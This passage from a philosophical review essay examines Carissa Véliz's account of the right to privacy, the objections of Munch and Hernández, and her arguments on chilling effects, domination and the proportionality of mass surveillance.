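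Munch's other objection is more damaging. It starts from Judith Jarvis Thomson's remark that if a neighbour invents a device for looking through walls, he violates your right to privacy when he points it at your house, not when he acquires the power to look. In Munch's version, Sophia buys an X-ray device to spy on Miranda but never does. Véliz's definition makes the purchase a violation, because it put Sophia in a position to invade Miranda's privacy easily and she intended to do so when she bought the device. Munch finds this implausible, and thinks that treating the power to spy like actual spying ignores an important moral difference.

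Véliz could reply that violations vary in seriousness, and that buying the device is a minor one. This helps a little, but it still seems odd that Miranda's right was violated in a shop she has never visited, by someone who then went home and changed her mind. Sophia had a bad intention, but she had not obtained anything of Miranda's.

### Violations as inquiry

Munch's own view is that every violation of the right to privacy is an act of inquiry. To inquire, you must want a question answered and take steps towards answering it. Munch connects inquiry with privacy by observing that people usually get knowledge by inquiring, and that other people's knowledge about you reduces your privacy. He offers inquiry only as a necessary condition for a violation, so some inquiries into other people's lives are innocent.

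Barrack and the NSA began inquiries by gathering evidence but never finished them, while Shoshana finished hers badly. In Munch's view, Sophia acquired the means to inquire but did not start, because she would have begun gathering evidence only when she switched on the device.

Hernández defends Véliz by supposing that the neighbour does point the device at your wall, but it is broken. The neighbour has surely still violated your right, and Hernández thinks Munch would have to deny this. Munch wouldn't have to, because he says that Sophia's inquiry would begin when she deployed the device, and an inquiry can fail. The example shows that an unsuccessful attempt can be a violation, which both sides accept, but it has no bearing on the purchase. The example of the prying colleague doesn't separate the two theories either, since asking questions is a very clear case of inquiry.

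A better defence is available elsewhere in Hernández's thesis, which proposes replacing "securing a position" with the idea that a fact has become knowable. A fact is knowable to you if you already have all the evidence you need and have only to take the last step. Dana's secrets are knowable to Tom once her diary is in his desk, and yours may be knowable to an agency that has stored your messages. Miranda's are not knowable to Sophia, who owns a machine but has no evidence. With this change, Véliz could keep her verdict on bulk collection and give up the one on the purchase. Hernández does not use the proposal this way, but it answers Munch more directly than the broken device does.

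Munch's account is also less clear about the purchase than he suggests. Sophia seems to meet both of his conditions, because she has a question about Miranda and buying the device is a step towards answering it. He excludes her by focusing on evidence-gathering, but he counts going to the library to look for books as part of an inquiry, and a trip to buy an X-ray device looks rather similar.

Munch makes the boundary even vaguer in his response to a case from Andrei Marmor. Bob is playing with his new X-ray machine and aims it at what he thinks is a bare wall in Mary's house. Marmor thinks Bob inadvertently violates Mary's right, although Bob isn't trying to find anything out. Munch responds by widening his account to cover steps that could form part of an inquiry, even if the person taking them has no question in mind. The wider account covers Bob's case, and it would help with indiscriminate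 collection, where the agency may have had no question about you in particular. But it could also cover buying the device, since that could form part of an inquiry too.

### Duties and confided secrets

Munch's account has trouble with privacy wrongs that involve no attempt to find anything out. If you tell a friend about your debts and the friend tells the whole office, that is one of the most familiar kinds of privacy violation. But the friend already knew about the debts, and it is hard to see the gossip as an inquiry.

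Véliz divides the duty to respect other people's right to privacy into a duty of ignorance and a duty of silence. The duty of ignorance is not to find out what is none of your business, and Tom breaks it by reading the diary. The duty of silence is not to pass on what you know, however you came to know it, and the friend breaks it in the office. The civic duty of reticence concerns your own privacy. You may be free to waive your right and publish something about yourself, yet still owe it to everyone else not to.

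Hernández objects that Véliz misexplains why betraying a confidence is wrong. Suppose you tell a friend about a diagnosis, and the friend later sells the news to your health insurer. According to Hernández, Véliz treats this as an ordinary invasion of privacy, because the friend makes you lose privacy to the insurer. But the friend gained access earlier, with your consent, and only the insurer gains access now. Hernández thinks that if Véliz appeals instead to the duty of silence, she can say only that the friend broke a duty related to the right to privacy, not that the friend violated the right itself. That seems too weak a criticism of someone who tells thousands of people about your money troubles.

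Véliz has good answers to both halves of this. Hernández defines invading someone's privacy as diminishing it without their consent, and the friend does that by telling the insurer. The definition doesn't require the invader to be the one who learns something. Véliz also makes silence part of the duty to respect the right, so breaking it isn't a separate and lesser offence. At most she needs to state that you can invade someone's privacy by giving a third person access. The same clarification would cover another of Hernández's examples, a guest who lets strangers into your house.

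Hernández's proposed remedy goes further, though, by adding misuse to the list of violations or widening the idea of an invasion to include any use of personal information without consent. Suppose your friend tells nobody about the diagnosis but uses it to frighten you into lending them money. Nobody has learned anything new, so you have lost no further privacy, and the friend has kept the duty of silence. On Véliz's account the friend has wronged you but has not violated your right to privacy, while Hernández would say that they have violated it. Hernández's view would also explain how an advertising algorithm could be part of a privacy violation when no person sees the data, but it would turn the right to privacy into a right over what other people do with knowledge they obtained honestly.

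## Why privacy matters and what is wrong with surveillance

Véliz argues in the book's opening chapters that people can't learn to do without privacy, because the need for it is older than any particular culture. If they could, the right to privacy would matter much less. According to Munch and Mainz, she wants to refute the view that privacy is only a "contingent preference".

### Need or preference

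The four traits that Véliz finds in humans and some other animals support different parts of her definition. The need to withdraw and discomfort at being stared at concern personal space. The ability to deceive is closer to informational privacy, since an animal gains little by hiding food if a rival sees where it goes. The desire to save face involves both, because embarrassment depends on who saw what happened and who hears about it later.

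Her other evidence comes from history and anthropology. In a passage that Kumar quotes, Véliz concludes that privacy is "as old as humanity, universal, deeply entrenched in social norms". "Universal" is a little stronger than her finding that almost all societies protect privacy, but a few exceptions wouldn't show that such a widespread need is just a fashion.

Stephen Downes, commenting on an article that makes a similar evolutionary argument, accepts that people may have some innate need for space. But he thinks that privacy itself is a very modern concept, and that attitudes to it depend on upbringing. He grew up in a small town where everybody knew his business, and still can't get used to closing the curtains or locking the door.

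Véliz can accept this much variation because, on her account, personal space grows and shrinks with local norms. Downes also learned in that town that the best way to deal with secrets is not to have any. He coped with exposure by having less to hide, so his experience hardly shows that people lose nothing without privacy.

The evidence counts against the idea that privacy is a recent invention, but it can't show by itself that privacy is good. Aggression is also old and widespread, and one of Véliz's four traits is the ability to deceive. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that if people have a deep need to get away from others, they will probably suffer when they can't. That is a good reason to keep cameras out of bedrooms, but a much weaker reason to object when a company buys a record of your supermarket purchases.

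### What privacy protects

Véliz therefore needs a separate argument about the value of privacy. Her simple argument in 2018 was that privacy is valuable because we value the interests it protects. According to Garcia Morales, the monograph connects privacy with the goods of autonomy, democracy, fairness, wellbeing, security, freedom and creativity.

The 2018 chapter explains several of these connections. Privacy supports autonomy because people can explore places and ideas without worrying about what onlookers will think. It supports wellbeing because walking through a crowd that ignores you gives you a rest from company. It protects security because criminals can use your address to steal your identity, and fairness because a business can use it to charge you more than your neighbour. Privacy also supports democracy by helping people vote, meet and disagree with those in power without putting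 themselves in danger.

Privacy also lets people behave differently with different people. Véliz answers the objection that this only helps them to be two-faced by arguing, following James Rachels, that patterns of behaviour partly define relationships. You can cry and swear in front of your best friend, but a teacher who did the same in front of students would be acting inappropriately, not more honestly.

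If privacy is valuable because of the interests it protects, it is less valuable when it protects bad ones. Drawn curtains, for example, also help a man hide that he beats his wife. Véliz can accept this, and according to Garcia Morales, she grants that some surveillance can bring protection and safety.

In *The Surveillance Delusion* (2022), her chapter in the *Oxford Handbook of Digital Ethics*, Véliz calls collecting data in medicine perfectly justified but objects to selling it. She also thinks that police surveillance of particular suspects, with a judge's warrant, works remarkably well. In her view, perhaps the best argument for mass surveillance is that people should accept being watched as part of a duty to protect one another from rights violations.

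### Abuse, conformity and domination

The monograph opens with the claim that privacy protects people from possible abuses of power. Data can be dangerous even if its collectors meant no harm. In the Institute for Ethics in AI's *A ticking time bomb*, Véliz points out that the Netherlands kept careful records of its population's religion before the Second World War. She adds in the handbook chapter that the Nazis searched local registers for data about Jews.

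A change in the law can have a similar effect. Véliz wrote *Digitization, Surveillance, Colonialism* (2022), an essay in the journal *Liberties*, after the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion. She warned that anti-abortion states could use text messages, location data and information from period-tracking apps to prosecute women seeking abortions and anyone who helped them.

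Having a company hold the data instead of the state offers little protection. As Véliz recounts in the handbook, the Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that the government needed a warrant to get location data from mobile phone masts. The Trump administration then bought access to a commercial database that mapped the movements of millions of phones.

Véliz compares present-day surveillance with that of the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, which had one spy or informer for every 66 citizens and still monitored only a little over a third of the population. *Government Surveillance, Privacy, and Legitimacy* (2022) contains a good reply to such comparisons. Democratic governments are less inclined to use surveillance to crush legitimate opposition or persecute stigmatised groups, so the moral difference between the NSA and the Stasi is significant.

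The amount of data collected is therefore a poor measure of how wrong surveillance is. But the Dutch case shows that a government's good intentions don't make its records safe, because they can fall into other hands. This argument is most convincing against collecting information that a persecutor would want and that others have little need for. It doesn't rule out all record-keeping, since no modern state could do without tax records.

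In another passage that Kumar quotes, Véliz also argues that surveillance "pressures the surveilled into conformity". In *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2016) provides some evidence for this from Wikipedia. He compared traffic to articles on privacy-sensitive topics before and after June 2013, when the NSA's internet surveillance became widely known, and found an immediate, statistically significant decline. The articles included ones that mentioned al-Qaeda, car bombs or the Taliban.

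Citizen Lab, the research group where Penney was a fellow, put the drop in page views at nearly 30 percent, while The Intercept (2016) reported 20 percent. Traffic fell further for topics that survey respondents considered especially sensitive, as one would expect if people feared being watched. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out every other cause, such as fading interest in terrorism. In *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era* (2025), Penney writes that the threat of surveillance deterred tens of millions of people, maybe more, but page views count visits, not people.

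The study also suggests a limit to the argument from conformity, since nobody avoided an article because of the NSA's programmes while they were still secret. Véliz has a different objection to secret surveillance, which she takes from Stanley Benn. Covert watchers deceive people about whether they are alone, and people with false beliefs about their situation can't make rational choices about how to act in it.

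The conformity that surveillance produces isn't always bad. The New World's *Everyday philosophy*, a column about Véliz's argument, mentions that people are more likely to pay for coffee in an office kitchen if there is a picture of a human eye on the honesty box, and few would complain about that. The objection has to be that surveillance also discourages people from doing things they have every right to do, such as reading about the Taliban.

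Véliz also calls surveillance "an act of domination". In a thought experiment from the handbook chapter that helps explain why, an intelligence agency collects all your data but promises never to look at it as long as you never criticise the government. You can trust the promise, and the data is perfectly secure. If you keep quiet, your data is as safe as if nobody had collected it, yet Véliz thinks the agency has still wronged you. On Pettit's republican view, the agency wrongs you because it has the power to interfere in your life if you displease it.

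The example is persuasive partly because the deal contains a threat, and much surveillance doesn't. A republican could also say that power stops being domination when the people subject to it can control how it is used. If a judge has to approve a wiretap and the suspect can later challenge it in court, the police may not dominate the suspect, even though they never asked for consent. The charge of domination is much stronger against secret bulk collection, which ordinary people have little chance to challenge.

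### Whom surveillance hurts most

Kumar objects that the book concentrates on Western contexts and could have looked more closely at how gender, caste and class combine to make some people especially vulnerable. Kumar also wanted more about the marginalised communities and whistleblowers who resist surveillance.

The cross-cultural chapter is only a partial answer. It helps against the claim that privacy is a Western luxury, but privacy practices could exist in almost every society and still serve men better than women, or the rich better than the poor.

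In 2018, Véliz observed that women often find privacy only by leaving the house and that a couple may kiss in the street because they can't afford a hotel. She warned that if privacy disappears from the streets, only the very rich will be able to secure it. Her definition of personal information can also cover caste, because people in a society that discriminates by caste have reason not to want to share theirs widely.

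The theory can therefore accommodate most of what Kumar asks for. But the omission matters for weighing surveillance against privacy. A practice may seriously harm a minority while barely affecting most people, and anyone who assesses its effects on "society" can easily miss this.

### Qualitative priority

*The teleological account of proportional surveillance* evaluates surveillance by weighing its moral goods against its moral bads. Véliz argues that the values on the two sides are too closely connected for a quantitative analysis, and that balancing them requires "qualitative priority" instead. Judging by her examples, this means first asking whether surveillance would damage what it is supposed to protect.

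Democracy is probably the clearest example. Suppose a country published how everyone had voted. Fraud would be easier to detect, and each fake ballot caught would count as a gain in a simple tally of benefits. But employers and officials could punish people for their votes, which would make the election less free even though the count was more accurate.

Journalists can't hold powerful people to account unless their sources can talk to them unobserved. The handbook chapter gives the example of Mexico, where nearly a third of the journalists murdered worldwide in 2020 were killed. Over 15,000 Mexicans were also on a list of more than 50,000 surveillance targets that the Pegasus Project investigated, making them the largest national group. Véliz suggests only that this may be no coincidence, and the figures don't support a much stronger claim.

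Véliz discusses security in the most detail. In the handbook chapter, she returns to the case she made in her thesis, *On privacy*, against mass surveillance as a response to terrorism. She again considers whether such surveillance is proportionate, necessary and effective, but is a little more cautious about its effectiveness than she was in the thesis. She reports that David Anderson's 2016 review found that bulk collection had helped to foil plots in Britain, while none of the many American inquiries had judged it effective. She strongly doubts that mass surveillance is effective, but assumes that it is for the sake of argument.

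Surveillance is proportionate if its benefits outweigh its harms, risks and wrongs, compared with doing nothing. It is necessary if no less harmful method would achieve comparable results. Véliz thinks mass surveillance is disproportionate because it violates the rights of a whole population, and unnecessary because targeted surveillance is less intrusive and seems to work better. American police who get a warrant find at least some of the evidence they expected in more than 80 percent of cases. Warrants therefore seldom lead to pointless searches, but this figure doesn't measure how many plots the police never suspect.

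Véliz follows the security expert Bruce Schneier, who gives three reasons why data mining is bad at finding terrorists: it makes too many errors, each attack is different, and terrorists try to avoid detection. The errors can be serious even when a program classifies 99 percent of people correctly. In a hypothetical country of 60 million people, 600 of them terrorists, such a program would flag 594 terrorists and about 600,000 innocent people, so only about one in a thousand of those flagged would be a terrorist.

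A defender of mass surveillance could reply that agencies don't have to use the data like this. They can start from a known suspect and look up whom the suspect has called, which avoids most of the false alarms. Véliz would then have to rely on the objection that agencies have no right to store everyone's data for such searches, and that they could get a warrant for the suspect's records. That is still a reasonable position, but it no longer depends on mass surveillance being ineffective.

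Mass surveillance may also make a country less secure. A future authoritarian government could take it over, or a hostile state could steal the data. Journalists at *The New York Times* used location data from a broker to track the US president through a Secret Service agent's phone. Encryption makes stolen data less useful, and Véliz argues in the thesis that it wouldn't seriously obstruct criminal investigations.

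Qualitative priority doesn't fully replace weighing, because surveillance can undermine security to different degrees. A camera in a bank vault hardly undermines it. Véliz allows the police to read a private diary to save a thousand lives, and the number of lives surely matters. Her method works best as a first test that rules out surveillance that defeats its own purpose.

Garcia Morales, who largely agrees with Véliz, thought parts of the book could have presented counterarguments more extensively. He doesn't say which ones, and the book has a chapter on the value of surveillance. But the same criticism applies at least to the handbook chapter, where Véliz covers Anderson's findings, the best evidence against her, in half a sentence.

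Véliz also briefly answers the philosopher Katerina Hadjimatheou, who argues that watching everyone stigmatises nobody. Véliz replies that secretly watching a suspect doesn't stigmatise the suspect either, since nobody knows about it. This is true only until other people learn of the suspicion. She has a better reply to another of Hadjimatheou's arguments, that people can plan around surveillance if it is open. You can leave embarrassing things out of your hand luggage, but you can't plan around surveillance that follows you all day.

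### The surveillance delusion

Véliz thinks people tolerate so much surveillance because of the "surveillance delusion", the mistaken belief that it has no significant moral costs. The handbook chapter gives two causes. The first is that the costs are hard to quantify. A company can easily calculate its income from personalised advertising, but nobody knows how to put a price on self-censorship or weaker journalism. The second is that the costs are delayed, since stolen data can remain unused for years and a democracy may survive disproportionate surveillance for some time.

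Dormandy adds in *Digital whiplash* that digital surveillance has few if any perceptible signs, and that human cognition developed for an analogue world. This fits well with Véliz's claims about animals. An app that records people's location doesn't make them uneasy the way a staring stranger does, so the instincts that show a need for privacy don't warn them when they are losing it.

People can also be wrong about how much privacy they have. The monograph has a chapter on such mistakes and how others manipulate them. A hidden camera leaves you with less privacy than you think, and a dummy camera leaves you with more, though you may act as cautiously in front of it as in front of a real one. The pressure to conform therefore comes from believing that someone may be watching, and a government could create it by spreading a rumour of surveillance.

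Almost everyone agrees that surveillance does some moral harm, but many think the harm is small and worth accepting. Véliz can't refute that view just by explaining why large harms would be hard to see, since small harms would be hard to see too. The benefits may be just as hard to see. Nobody can count the crimes a camera deterred, although Véliz notes that the evidence on deterrence is contradictory and that some of it suggests cameras work no better than streetlights.

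In 2018 Véliz compared the loss of privacy to pollution, in which many trivial acts add up to damage that people notice too late. It is a good comparison, but people came to accept the dangers of pollution largely because scientists measured them. Studies like Penney's have started to do the same for the loss of privacy. The Institute for Ethics in AI quotes Véliz as saying that about 92 percent of people have had a bad experience online related to privacy, so the harm can't be entirely invisible.

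Two parts of Véliz's case don't depend on measurement. First, if bulk collection violates everyone's right to privacy, it is wrong whatever happens later. Second, some losses are irreversible, since nobody can take back leaked data, and this justifies caution even when the risk is uncertain. Her warnings about the decline of democracy are harder to support without measurement, because they depend on a prediction.

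### Does digitization imply surveillance?

The "Law of Digitization", that digitization implies surveillance, is false if taken literally. A library that scans a medieval manuscript isn't watching anybody. The handbook chapter itself describes MIT researchers who looked for new antibiotics by using AI to analyse chemical compounds, which doesn't require anyone's personal data. Véliz derives the law from the fact that data makes things trackable, but something can be trackable without being tracked, even when the data is personal. She insists on this distinction when she says that Dana loses no privacy if Tom leaves her diary shut. If Dana types the diary on an encrypted laptop that never goes online, she has digitized it without giving anyone else access.

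A weaker version is much more plausible, namely that digitizing people's lives makes surveillance cheap and that companies and governments usually take advantage of this. The data can also reveal more than anyone expected. In 2006 Netflix published supposedly anonymous film ratings from about half a million customers. Researchers identified some of the customers by comparing the ratings and their dates with public reviews on another site. A lesbian mother sued the company for putting her at risk of being outed.

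The weaker version also fits better with *The eye in your pocket* (Véliz, 2026), an essay in the magazine *Aeon*. Véliz calls surveillance and prediction the "two original sins" of digital technology, but stresses that phones and apps are artefacts, and that no artefact is inevitable in all its details. She argues that people with little knowledge of ethics or politics designed most of them and hardly considered what they might do to democracy. If surveillance is a design choice, engineers could build a bus ticket or a map that works without recording where each person has been.
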